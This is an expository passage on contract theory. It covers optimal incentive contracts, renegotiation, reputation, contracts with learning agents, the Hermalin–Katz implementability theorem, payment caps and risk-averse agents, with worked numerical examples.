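In the basic model, the principal gains nothing by randomizing over contracts. If she commits to tossing a coin after the work is done to choose between a bonus of 2 and one of 4, a risk-neutral agent responds as he would to a bonus of 3. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, use this kind of linearity to put contracts, Stackelberg games and persuasion into one model, in which the leader picks a point from a convex set (one that contains every average of its points). They also allow the agent to have private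 information and give an efficient way to find the leader's best scheme. But if the leader has to offer every type of agent the same terms, some versions of the problem become hard to solve even approximately.

A leader may need both kinds of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, give an example in which the leader chooses between Top and Bottom and the follower has three replies. The leader's payoff again comes first:

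| Follower's reply | Leader plays Bottom | Leader plays Top |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 2 | −1, −2 |
| Right | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

The leader wants Bottom and Left, worth 2 to her, but the follower prefers Middle against Bottom. Playing Top some of the time makes Middle less attractive, but he would then choose Right, which is better for him than Left unless she plays Top for certain. She therefore cannot get more than 0 without payments. If she always plays Bottom and relies on payments alone, she has to offer him 2 for choosing Left, which also leaves her with 0.

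Now suppose she commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and promises to pay him 1 if the result is Bottom and Left. Each of his three actions then has an expected payoff of 2/3 for him. He breaks the tie in her favour by playing Left, and her expected payoff is $-1/3 + 2/3 \cdot (2 - 1) = 1/3$. Her commitment to play Top some of the time lowers the value of Middle to him, so it costs her less to get him to play Left. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare this to a government that sets both its own policies and a system of subsidies.

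With one follower, the leader can still find her best commitment by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. With two or more followers who respond to each other, the problem is NP-complete, so it probably has no efficient solution. The leader can solve it efficiently if she can also send the followers signals that depend on her own action.

In these games the leader sees what the follower does and can pay for it directly. She has to pay him only the difference between his payoff from his best alternative and his payoff from the action she wants. In the running example she would pay 2 for careful work, and the additional 0.5 she pays under $(0, 0, 3)$ is his rent.

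### Renegotiation, courts and reputation

The theory assumes that the contract the agent reads is the one that will apply at the end. Even if a court would stop the principal from breaking the contract, it will usually let the two parties agree to replace it. This is a problem when the agent is risk averse. Suppose he has done the careful job under $(0, 0, 3)$ and values his 5/6 chance of getting 3 the same as a certain 2.2. The principal expects to pay 2.5. Before the outcome is known, both would gain by switching to a flat payment of 2.3, since the effort is already spent and the original contract now only exposes the agent to risk. But if the agent expects this switch from the start, he will idle, because he will get 2.3 whatever he does.

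In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole found that when the parties can renegotiate after the agent chooses his effort but before the outcome is known, no contract makes him choose high effort for certain. In equilibrium he randomizes over effort levels, and the principal does not insure him fully because she is unsure which level he chose. Renegotiation therefore weakens incentives but does not eliminate them.

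Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991) that renegotiation can even help the principal. Suppose she sees the agent's effort but cannot prove it in court. If he worked carefully, she offers him a flat 2.2, the contract's value to him. If he idled, she offers nothing, because the contract is then worth nothing to him. He has the same reason to work as before but no longer bears any risk, and she saves 0.3. This requires her to see his effort, which the basic model rules out.

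Renegotiation is much less of a threat in the risk-neutral model of the running example. Once the agent has exerted effort, any change that lowers the principal's expected payment lowers the agent's expected income by the same amount, so he refuses it. The contract $(0, 0, 3)$ therefore stays in force as long as changing it requires his consent.

A principal who refuses to pay does not need the agent's consent, and his usual protection against her is a court. As with the barber's "especially good" haircut, a court can help only if it can check the outcome. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out payments automatically, often on a blockchain, can sometimes take the court's place. Dütting and colleagues distinguish them from contract theory, which is about what the payments should be. Holding the client's money in escrow until the result is known would serve the same purpose as a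 smart contract. Smart contracts and escrow both still need a reliable way to establish the outcome.

Reputation can replace enforcement if the principal expects to need the agent again. Suppose there is a chance $\delta$ of another round after each one, and the agent will never again work for a principal who has cheated him. Withholding the bonus saves her 3 today. Paying it preserves an expected 3.5 in every later round, which adds up to $3.5\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. She therefore keeps her word if

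$$3.5\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 3,$$

which means that $\delta$ is at least 6/13, or about 46 percent.

This argument fails if both parties know which round is the last. The principal has no reason to pay in that round, so the agent makes no effort in it, so she has no reason to pay in the round before, and so on back to the first. The argument also fails for a client who hires a stranger once, unless other workers hear how she behaved. People sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, as the bonuses in Fehr's experiment suggest, but the model does not include this behavior.

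### When the agent writes the contract

In many markets, the party who does the work also sets the terms. For example, cloud companies that train machine-learning models publish price lists for customers to choose from. *Agent-Designed Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) models this case. A service provider, the agent, commits to a menu in which each option specifies an action and a payment for every outcome. The user, the principal, picks an option or rejects the menu. If the user picks one, the provider takes an action the user cannot see, and the user pays according to the outcome.

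The hidden action now limits the party who writes the contract. In the running example, the provider would like to charge a flat 6 for the careful job, which is its full value to the user. She should refuse, because he would idle with 6 guaranteed. He can instead ask her to hand over whatever the project brings in, which is the contract $(0, 1, 7)$. He then works carefully, as he does when the principal sells him the project, and he keeps 4 while she breaks even. The parties also create a total of 4 under $(0, 0, 3)$, the contract the principal writes, but she then gets 3.5 of it.

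A contract must make the provider want to do what he promises, and this sets a minimum price. For careful work the minimum is an average payment of 2.5, because no contract that pays less on average makes careful work his best response. Suppose careful work is worth only 2.3 to another user. It costs the provider 2, so both could gain from a price between 2 and 2.3, but at that price she would have no reason to believe that he would work carefully.

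Providers usually face many types of user, which makes the best menu hard to find. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best menu's profit. Menus with a small fixed number of options are manageable, and a menu with $k$ options can earn at least a fraction $k/\min(n, \ell)$ of the best possible profit, where $n$ is the number of user types and $\ell$ the number of actions.

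Agent-designed contracts challenge the usual assumption that the principal leads, and they change who gets the surplus. The user must still commit to the payments she accepts. If she could refuse to pay once the model was trained, the provider would have no reason to train it.

### When the agent learns from past pay

So far the agent has read the contract and calculated his best response. An intern or a new member of a team often cannot do this, because nobody has written down what earns a reward. Instead, he tries things, sees which ones are rewarded and adjusts.

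Economists and computer scientists usually describe such an agent by his regret, which is the difference per round between what he earned and what he would have earned by playing the best single action in hindsight every round. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule that drives regret towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the payoffs.

If the principal offers the same contract in every round, a no-regret agent ends up best-responding to it. Lin and Chen (2024) show in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that the principal then doesn't need the power to commit. In their model, the agent settles on his behaviour in each round before she chooses her strategy, which reverses the Stackelberg order. By repeating one well-chosen strategy, she still gets close to the Stackelberg value, which is the most she could earn by committing in advance against an agent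 who best-responds.

However, she may do better by being inconsistent. Many common learning algorithms are mean-based: they keep a running score of how well each action would have done so far and rarely pick one that is clearly behind. Suppose the running example lasts 300 rounds. The principal offers $(0, 0, 3)$, plus a sliver to break the tie, for 200 rounds and then pays nothing for the last 100. Ignoring luck, the scores develop as follows:

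| | Idle | Routine | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 rounds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After 250 rounds | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| After 300 rounds | 0 | 0 | −100 |

For the first 200 rounds the agent works carefully. Once the pay stops, careful work loses 2 a round and routine work loses 1, so he switches to the routine job. He stays with it for 100 unpaid rounds because the losses only slowly offset its good record. The principal earns $200 \cdot 3.5 + 100 \cdot 4 = 1{,}100$, compared with 1,050 if she had kept paying, while the agent ends with nothing instead of 150.

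*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus et al., 2024) describes a free-fall contract, in which the principal pays the agent a share of the project's value for a time and then nothing. In the paper's example, success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. The agent can idle, spend 1/6 for a half chance of success, or spend 1/2 for certain success. The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 a round. If she instead pays a share just above 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that, she averages 5/12 a round, which is 25% more.

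They also prove that if the principal can use only linear contracts, no sequence of them beats the best free-fall contract. The proof starts with any sequence and first merges neighbouring stretches in which the agent takes the same action, replacing the shares in them with their average. This changes neither his behaviour nor his total pay. Where he is indifferent between actions, a tiny raise makes him choose the more productive one. He then only switches to less productive actions over time. The principal does better by moving any pay she still offers during this decline to the start, where it keeps him at a more productive action for longer. The result is a free-fall contract, with one share followed by no pay. Without the restriction to linear contracts, the result can fail. In an example with four actions, free fall earns at most 0.753 a round and a more complicated sequence earns at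 least 0.764.

The agent can also gain from this. In some cases the principal earns about the same from every action she might induce with a fixed contract, although some actions create far more welfare than others. The prospect of a free fall later gives her a reason to pay for the best action early on, and the agent keeps part of the extra welfare. Guruganesh and colleagues construct cases in which both parties gain by a factor that grows without limit as the number of actions increases.

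The principal also has to know when the relationship will end. If the 300 rounds in our example turn out to be 315 and she goes on paying nothing, the agent idles through the extra 15 and her average drops below the 3.5 she could have had all along. Going back to a bonus of 3 would not help, because the average bonus would stay below 3 and he would do only routine work. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, for any percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, enough uncertainty about the end date makes it impossible for her to guarantee that advantage.

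An agent who reads the contract would stop work in round 201, so these results apply only to agents who judge actions by their past results. There is some evidence that such agents exist. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that bids in online advertising auctions move in cycles and look like the output of algorithms. He also cites work by Noam Nisan and Gali Noti in which a method based on low regret predicted people's behaviour in experiments better than classical models did. But low regret is a weaker property than being mean-based, and evidence of it does not show that anyone would work unpaid for 100 rounds.

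A learner can protect himself by keeping his swap regret low, a stricter standard than low ordinary regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) defines swap regret by comparing what a learner did with every fixed rule for replacing one action by another. The agent in the example ended with 0 and has no ordinary regret, because no single action played throughout would have given him more. But replacing the routine job with idling every time would have left him 100 better off, so his swap regret is large.

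The principal cannot earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value against an agent whose swap regret vanishes, even if she knows his algorithm and changes her contract every round. We can group the rounds by the agent's action and average the contracts offered in each group. Low swap regret means that his action in each group is nearly a best response to that group's average contract. The principal can earn only slightly more than the Stackelberg value when the agent nearly best-responds to a contract, so the same bound holds for the whole sequence.

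When the follower has little at stake, even a small regret can let the leader earn much more than her Stackelberg value. In one of Hartline's games, the right choice is worth at most 0.01 to the follower, and an average regret of 0.005 lets the leader earn 0.5, although the Stackelberg value is 0. Her advantage disappears as the follower learns, but this may take a long time. His mistakes can also hurt her. Lin and Chen show that if his swap regret is $\delta$ per round, her gain over the Stackelberg value is at most of order $\delta$, while her loss can be of order $\sqrt{\delta}$. The loss can be larger because his average regret is only $\delta$ if, with probability $\sqrt{\delta}$, he takes an action that is $\sqrt{\delta}$ worse for him but far worse for her.

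Low swap regret is no longer enough if the agent has private information, such as a cost only he knows. Hartline reports that such games require stronger conditions. For repeated auctions of a single item, *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) shows how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one that the auctioneer cannot exploit, even if she changes the auction format over time.

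## Which actions a contract can bring about

A principal can only choose among the actions that some contract would lead the agent to take. An action $i$ is implementable if at least one contract $t \geq 0$ makes it a best response, meaning that

$$T_i - c_i \geq T_k - c_k \quad \text{for every other action } k.$$

The inequality is weak, so a tie is enough. Dütting and colleagues therefore call such an action "implementable up to tie-breaking".

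An implementable action may not be worth implementing. In the running example, the principal can get the routine job done, but careful work earns her more. If the routine job cost the agent 100, she could still get him to do it by paying 294 for the middle outcome and nothing for the others. Routine work would leave him $294/2 - 100 = 47$, and careful work would leave him the same, $294/6 - 2 = 47$. She would pay 147 on average for routine work worth 4.

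Nor does an implementable action have to be the agent's only best response. Some actions are implementable only through a tie, and one appears below. (A later section deals with what the agent does then.)

Linear contracts cannot bring about every implementable action. Dütting and colleagues explain that these contracts bring about only the actions on the upper envelope of the lines $\alpha R_i - c_i$. Suppose the routine job costs 1.5 instead of 1. The agent loses money on it at any share below 3/8, and careful work pays him better at any share above 1/4, so he never chooses the routine job under a linear contract. But the principal can implement it by paying 2 for either of the two better outcomes and nothing for the worst. The agent then keeps 0.5 from routine work and 0 from careful work or idling.

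### An action that no bonus can reach

Suppose there are only two outcomes, failure and success, and three actions:

| | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let $d$ be the bonus, meaning the extra amount the principal pays for success. The agent prefers action 2 to action 1, doing nothing, only if $d/2 \geq 1.5$, so $d$ must be at least 3. He prefers action 2 to action 3 only if $d/2 - 1.5 \geq d - 2$, so $d$ must be at most 1. No bonus meets both conditions, because any bonus large enough to make action 2 better than action 1 makes action 3 better still.

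If action 2 costs 0.8, the bonuses that satisfy the same two comparisons are those from 1.6 to 2.4. With a bonus of 2, for example, the agent gets 0.2 from action 2 and 0 from the other two. In general, if action 2 costs $c$, the bonus has to lie between $2c$ and $4 - 2c$, which is possible only if $c$ is at most 1. At a cost of exactly 1, action 2 is implementable only with a bonus of 2, and only through a tie, because the agent then gets 0 from all three actions.

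Action 2 is implementable only if it costs at most 1, because an agent who tosses a fair coin between actions 1 and 3 also succeeds half the time, at an average cost of 1.

MLRP holds whether action 2 costs 1.5 or 0.8, because it is a condition on the probabilities and uses the costs only to rank the actions, which have the same order in both versions. So MLRP does not guarantee that a middle action is implementable. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, notes that it does make the highest effort level implementable, because that level makes the best outcome most likely.

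### The Hermalin–Katz theorem

Cheap imitation turns out to be the only obstacle. The theorem comes from Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, the paper on renegotiation from the previous section. Action $i$ fails to be implementable exactly when there are weights $\gamma_k \geq 0$ on the other actions, adding up to 1, such that

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_k q_{kj} = q_{ij} \;\text{ for every outcome } j, \qquad \sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_k c_k < c_i.$$

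In other words, some mixture of the other actions produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities and costs less on average.

If such a mixture exists, no contract can implement action $i$. Payments depend only on the outcome, so the mixture gives the agent the same expected payment as action $i$ under every contract. It costs the agent less, so its payoff is higher. The mixture's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs, so at least one of those actions must beat action $i$, and the agent can choose it without randomizing. Which action it is can depend on the contract. In the example, action 1 beats action 2 at any bonus below 3, and action 3 beats it at any bonus above 1.

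The converse, which Sekiguchi calls surprising, is that whenever no contract implements an action, a cheaper imitation must exist. The proof uses linear programming. A contract that implements action $i$ is a list of payments $t_j \geq 0$ with

$$\sum_j (q_{ij} - q_{kj})\, t_j \geq c_i - c_k \quad \text{for every } k \neq i.$$

Finding one is a linear program with nothing to minimize. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual gives each alternative action a weight $\lambda_k \geq 0$ and looks for

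$$\max \sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k (c_i - c_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k (q_{ij} - q_{kj}) \leq 0 \;\text{ for every } j.$$

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Setting every weight to zero satisfies the dual's constraints. When a dual has a feasible solution, the duality theorem leaves only two possibilities: either the original program has a solution too, or the dual's value can grow without limit.
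2. So if no contract implements action $i$, some weights give the dual a positive value. They cannot all be zero, and dividing each by their sum gives weights $\gamma_k$ that add up to 1.
3. The value is still positive after the division, so $c_i - \sum_k \gamma_k c_k > 0$. The mixture is cheaper than action $i$.
4. The constraints now read $\sum_k \gamma_k q_{kj} \geq q_{ij}$ for every outcome. Each side adds up to 1 across the outcomes, so neither side can be larger anywhere without being smaller somewhere else. The two sides are therefore equal, and the mixture has the same outcome distribution as action $i$.

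In the failing example, a weight of 1 on each of actions 1 and 3 meets the constraints and gives the dual a value of $1.5 + (1.5 - 2) = 1$. Scaling up the weights increases this value without limit. If action 2 costs 0.8 instead, the same weights give $0.8 + (0.8 - 2) = -0.4$, and scaling them up makes the value more negative.

It follows that an action is implementable, whatever it costs the agent, if no mixture of the other actions has the same outcome distribution. Hermalin and Katz call this the convex-hull condition. It holds, for instance, if the action makes some outcome more likely than any other action does. In the running example, the worst outcome is most likely under idling, the middle one under routine work and the best one under careful work, so all three actions meet the condition. The principal could therefore induce routine work even if it cost the agent 100.

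It also follows that if both parties are risk neutral, the action with the greatest welfare is always implementable. Otherwise, some mixture of other actions would produce the same distribution of outcomes at a lower expected cost. The mixture would then have higher welfare, and so would at least one of the actions in it. In the example where action 2 cannot be implemented, it never has the greatest welfare, because it is worse than action 1 if success is worth less than 3 and worse than action 3 if success is worth more than 1.

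This guarantee can fail if the agent is risk averse. In an example from Sekiguchi, three actions succeed with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and success is worth 5 to the principal. A payment of $w$ gives the agent satisfaction of $\sqrt{w}$, and the effort each action requires reduces his satisfaction by 0, 1 and, say, 1.9 respectively. To make up for a loss of 1.9, the principal has to pay $1.9^2 = 3.61$. If she could observe his action, her expected profits from the three would be 0.5, 1.5 and 0.89, so she would choose the middle one. But the agent can get the same chance of success by tossing a coin between the other two, which reduces his satisfaction by only 0.95 on average, so no contract can implement the middle action. The same happens whenever the loss of satisfaction from the third action is between $\sqrt{3}$ and 2.

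Whether the agent can toss a coin does matter if the contract is vague. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent who does not know which of several payment rules will apply and judges each action by the rule that pays least for it. In one of its examples, recast here as tile-making, the agent can make a red or a blue tile at a cost of 1, or use a process that costs 3 and produces either color with equal probability. No ordinary contract can implement the random process, since the agent can imitate it at a cost of 1 by tossing a coin to choose the color. But suppose the principal will pay 6 for one color and nothing for the other, without revealing which. The random process then earns 3 on average under either rule, which covers its cost, while a tile of a chosen color might earn nothing. The contract still fails if the agent can toss a coin, because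 choosing the color that way also earns 3 on average and costs only 1.

With ambiguity of this kind, the principal can implement any action unless a single other action has the same outcome distribution at a lower cost. In another of their examples, she earns 10 this way from an action that no ordinary contract can implement, compared with 1 from the best ordinary contract. But if the agent may toss a coin to choose between red and blue, he expects 3 under either rule at a cost of 1, and the advantage disappears. Randomizing like this is easy, so the method seems to depend on an agent who is pessimistic and doesn't think of doing it.

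### Floors and caps on pay

Limited liability does not rule out any action that the principal could otherwise implement. She can remove the fines from any contract by adding the largest fine to every payment, and the agent's best responses stay the same because every payment rises by the same amount. In the running example, the contract that sells the project is $(-4, -3, 3)$, and adding 4 turns it into $(0, 1, 7)$. The agent works carefully under both, but the average payment rises from 2 to 6. Limited liability makes careful work more expensive, since even the cheapest contract without fines that implements it costs her 2.5. The next section shows how to find the lowest cost.

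If a contract must never pay less for a better outcome, it cannot bring about some actions. A principal might want this rule because an agent who earns more for a middling result than for a good one has a reason to spoil the good one. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that an action is implementable under this rule if and only if no lower-cost mixture of other actions is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome. The routine job at a cost of 100 fails this test because careful work costs 2 and is at least as likely to reach every level, so the agent would always prefer careful work.

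A cap on payments also rules out actions. Suppose every payment in the running example must lie between 0 and $B$. Careful work requires $t_3$ to exceed $t_2$ by at least 3, so it is implementable only if $B$ is at least 3. The routine job requires $B$ to be at least 1, and below that the agent idles whatever the principal offers. If fines were possible, a cap of 2.5 would be enough for careful work, because under $(0, -0.5, 2.5)$ the agent breaks even on all three actions.

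Caps like this are common. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, point out that a firm can hardly pay a manager more than the firm is worth, and that it may not want its sales staff to earn more than their supervisors. For much of the 1980s, Swedish labor law set both a floor and a ceiling on pay in certain professions. Together, a floor and a ceiling limit how strong incentives can be.

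The cap has this effect only if someone other than the principal sets it. If she sets her own budget, she can take any contract that implements the action and budget for its largest payment. *Delegated Classification* (2023) uses this argument to show that the same actions are implementable whether she minimizes the budget or the expected payment.

*Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a principal who hires agents one after another from a fixed budget, so each payment leaves less for later agents. In one example, the budget is 1 and each agent gets the contract with the lowest expected payment. That contract pays for only one outcome, and once that outcome occurs, less than 1/2 remains, which is too little for any contract to motivate the later agents.

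### What a richer signal adds

In the basic model the outcome has two roles: it determines the principal's reward, and it is her only evidence of what the agent did. But she can base payment on any evidence that both sides can check. Suppose that in the failing example an unsuccessful attempt leaves a draft behind, while doing nothing leaves nothing:

| | Nothing | Draft | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
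| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No mixture of actions 1 and 3 produces a draft, so the principal can now implement action 2 whatever it costs the agent. If it costs him 1.5, the principal can pay 1.5 for either a draft or a success. The agent then breaks even on action 2, as he does by doing nothing, and would lose 0.5 on action 3.

Extra detail never makes an action harder to implement, because the principal can ignore it and pay the same for results she could not tell apart before. But it helps only if the evidence is costly to fake. Suppose the agent can also produce a sham draft at a cost of 0.1, and the principal cannot tell it from a real one. Tossing a coin between the sham and action 3 gives a draft or a success with equal probability, at an average cost of 1.05. Action 2 costs 1.5, so again no contract can bring it about.

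In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) let a third party, such as a platform that reports on its freelancers, design the signal that the principal sees. The principal then offers the contract that is best for her given that signal, so an action counts as implementable only if she also wants to implement it. With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, a suitable signal with just two values, high and low, exists for any costly action whose welfare is nonnegative and at least that of the cheapest costly action.

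In the running example, careful work passes this test because its welfare is 4 and that of routine work is 3. Suppose the signal is always high after careful work and high half the time after routine work, and that an idle agent gets nothing. The principal pays 2 for a high signal, and the agent works carefully and breaks even. The principal keeps 4. If the platform makes the signal less informative, so that routine work produces a high signal two thirds of the time, she has to pay 3. She then keeps 3 and the agent keeps 1. If routine work produces a high signal any more often than that, she does better to pay a flat 1 and settle for routine work.

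## The cheapest contract for an action and the best contract overall

The linear program of the last section finds out whether any contract implements an action, and it has nothing to minimize. The principal also cares what the contract costs her. With the expected payment as its objective, the same program finds the min-pay contract for action $i$, the contract that implements it at the lowest expected payment:

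$$\min_{t \geq 0}\; \sum_j q_{ij} t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_{ij} t_j - c_i \geq \sum_j q_{kj} t_j - c_k \;\text{ for every } k \neq i.$$

The program for each action has one variable for each outcome and one constraint for each alternative action. The principal solves all the programs, drops any action whose program has no solution, and picks the remaining action with the largest $R_i - T_i$. She can't do better, because any contract leads to some action, and the min-pay contract for that action costs her no more.

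This is Grossman and Hart's method, adapted to a risk-neutral agent. Risk neutrality makes their convex program linear. The method assumes that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal is paying for, an assumption discussed in the next section.

In the running example, idling needs no payment and brings her nothing. For the routine job the program is

$$\min\; \tfrac12 t_2 + \tfrac12 t_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 t_2 + \tfrac12 t_3 - 1 \geq t_1, \quad t_3 - t_2 \leq 3.$$

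The first constraint makes routine work at least as good for the agent as idling, and the second stops him from switching to careful work. The expected payment can't fall below 1, and $(0,1,1)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$ all achieve it. For the careful job it is

$$\min\; \tfrac16 t_2 + \tfrac56 t_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_3 - t_2 \geq 3, \quad \tfrac16 t_2 + \tfrac56 t_3 - 2 \geq t_1.$$

Anything paid for the middle outcome would force up the payment for the best one, so $t_2 = 0$ and $t_3 = 3$.

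| Action | A min-pay contract | Expected payment | Agent keeps | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Careful | (0, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The best contract is again $(0,0,3)$. Of the two constraints for careful work, only the comparison with the routine job holds with equality. If the routine job's cost to the agent fell by 0.1, the required gap would grow to 3.3 and careful work would cost the principal 2.75. A small change in the appeal of idling would not affect what the principal pays.

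### Why the agent keeps 0.5

The agent's rent is $3/2 - 1$, which is what he could get from the routine job under the same contract. The principal has to leave him at least that much to make careful work attractive.

If the principal could fine the agent, she could instead make the routine job worth less to him, and the contract $(0, -0.5, 2.5)$ from the last section would leave him no rent. The rent therefore results from limited liability. As in Laffont and Martimort's example, she may choose not to pay it. If the best outcome were worth 5 to her instead of 7, careful work would still create more welfare than routine work, but she would keep only 1.83 from it, compared with 2 from routine work.

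Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, gives an example with larger stakes. An executive can raise the chance of a profit of 400 from 1/2 to 9/10 at a cost to himself of 10, and he could get 5 elsewhere. To make him work, the company must pay at least 25 more for a profit than for none. Since it cannot fine him, it pays 25 for a profit and 0 otherwise, which leaves him with 12.5 on average after the cost of his effort. Other executives would take the job for less, but the company would turn them down, because lower pay for success would remove their reason to work. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used a related argument in 1984 to explain unemployment. Rasmusen also mentions the contractors who built San Francisco's BART subway, who had to post 100 percent performance bonds. The company pays the executive a rent because he has nothing to forfeit. A bond gives the agent something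 to forfeit, but a poor worker can't post one.

### Payment for the most telling outcome

With only two actions, the min-pay contract has a simple form. Call them high effort $H$ and low effort $L$. The principal minimizes $\sum_j q_{Hj} t_j$ subject to

$$\sum_j (q_{Hj} - q_{Lj})\, t_j \geq c_H - c_L.$$

Suppose the principal spends one unit of expected payment on outcome $j$, so that $q_{Hj} t_j = 1$. This raises the left side of the incentive constraint by $1 - q_{Lj}/q_{Hj}$, which is largest where the likelihood ratio $q_{Hj}/q_{Lj}$ is highest. She therefore gets the most incentive for her money by putting the whole payment on that outcome.

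For careful against routine work, the ratio is 5/3 for the best outcome. Each unit she spends on that outcome adds $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$ to the incentive, and she needs 1, so she spends 2.5. A unit spent on the middle outcome changes the incentive by $1 - 3 = -2$. Dütting and colleagues note that the rule still holds if we add a free action that always leads to a worthless outcome, like idling here. In general, *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows that when there are $n$ actions, some min-pay contract pays for at most $n-1$ outcomes.

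The rule works like a statistical test of whether the agent made the effort. The principal pays only for the result that is the strongest evidence that he did. Her rewards $r_j$ don't affect which result she pays for, because they don't appear in the program. She uses them only to decide which action to pay for.

Taken literally, this can produce some very odd contracts. Suppose one careful job in a hundred moves the customer to write a letter of thanks, and a routine job never does. The principal should then pay 200 for a letter and nothing for anything else. The careful agent gets 2 on average, which covers his cost, and the rent disappears. But 99 careful jobs in 100 go unpaid, and she needs to have 200 at hand. (A principal with a tight budget would look for the min-budget contract, which a later section covers.)

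### A risk-averse agent

Most people would refuse to work for a 1 percent chance of 200. Suppose the agent's satisfaction from a payment $t$ is $u(t)$, where each extra unit of money adds less than the one before, and that effort costs him $c_H$ or $c_L$ in satisfaction. He can get satisfaction $U$ elsewhere. To induce high effort, the principal minimizes $\sum_j q_{Hj} t_j$ subject to

$$\sum_j q_{Hj}\, u(t_j) - c_H \geq U, \qquad \sum_j (q_{Hj} - q_{Lj})\, u(t_j) \geq c_H - c_L.$$

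The first condition makes him accept and the second makes him work. Give them the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which measure how much a slightly stricter condition would cost her. Setting the derivative with respect to $t_j$ to zero gives

$$q_{Hj} = \lambda\, q_{Hj}\, u'(t_j) + \mu\,(q_{Hj} - q_{Lj})\, u'(t_j),$$

and dividing by $q_{Hj}\, u'(t_j)$ gives the condition in Holmström's lecture:

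$$\frac{1}{u'(t_j)} = \lambda + \mu \left(1 - \frac{q_{Lj}}{q_{Hj}}\right).$$

The left side rises with pay and $\mu$ is positive, so pay rises with the likelihood ratio. This is the pattern of bonuses and pay cuts described in the first section. If $\mu$ were zero, pay would be the same for every outcome, and the agent would bear no risk.

For example, let $u(t) = \sqrt t$ and keep the probabilities of the careful and routine jobs. Suppose the jobs lower the agent's satisfaction by 2 and 1, and he could get a satisfaction of 1 elsewhere. If the principal could see him work, she would pay a flat 9 for careful work, since $\sqrt 9 - 2 = 1$. She can't, and under a flat 9 he would do the routine job. The two conditions then require $\sqrt{t_3} - \sqrt{t_2} = 3$ and an average $\sqrt t$ of 3, so $\sqrt{t_2} = 0.5$ and $\sqrt{t_3} = 3.5$. She pays 0.25 for the middle outcome and 12.25 for the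 best.

These payments satisfy Holmström's condition with $\lambda = 6$ and $\mu = 2.5$. The value $\lambda = 6$ alone gives the flat payment of 9. The best outcome is mild evidence of care and adds 3.25 to that payment, while the middle outcome is stronger evidence against care and reduces it by 8.75.

On average she pays 10.25, which is 1.25 more than if she could see his effort. Unlike the agent in the risk-neutral example, who gained a rent of 0.5, this agent is no better off for the extra pay. It only compensates him for the risk, leaving him with the satisfaction of 1 that he could get elsewhere. The extra cost can also lead the principal to choose less effort. Routine work costs her 4 and exposes the agent to no risk, because she can tell if he idles. If careful work is worth between 5 and 6.25 more to her than routine work, she would ask for careful work if she could see his effort,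 but she settles for routine work because she can't.

### Which further evidence is worth using

If the principal can also observe another signal, such as a supervisor's report, Holmström's condition still applies, with the joint probability of outcome and report replacing the outcome's probability. For a given outcome, pay should vary with the report if and only if the likelihood ratio does. A further signal is therefore valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the outcome does not provide. Holmström and Steven Shavell each published this result, known as the informativeness principle, in 1979.

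Even a very noisy report can help the principal if pay depends on it only slightly. The gain in incentives is roughly proportional to the size of that dependence, while the extra pay a risk-averse agent needs for bearing a small risk is proportional to the square of that size, so the gain is larger when the dependence is small enough.

Holmström's 1979 paper illustrates this with a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average. The longer it runs, the more he earns. Suppose the machine also has a component he doesn't look after, and the owner can tell which part failed. For the same running time, he should earn more if the other component failed, because that failure is weaker evidence about his effort. Similarly, if a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the size of the loss, the size of the loss is no evidence of carelessness, so the insurer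 should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

The principle has considerably influenced arguments about executive pay. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, among others, have argued that chief executives should not profit from a booming economy, and that firms should compare their executives' performance with that of competitors. Holmström agrees in many cases, but he wouldn't take the oil price fully out of an oil executive's pay, because the executive also decides how much to invest and should consider the price when doing so.

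*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that the original result assumes the first-order approach, in which the agent considers only small changes in effort. When he is actually tempted by a large change, evidence about small ones may be useless to the principal. Similarly, in the running example, better evidence of idling would not save her anything when the agent is tempted by the routine job.

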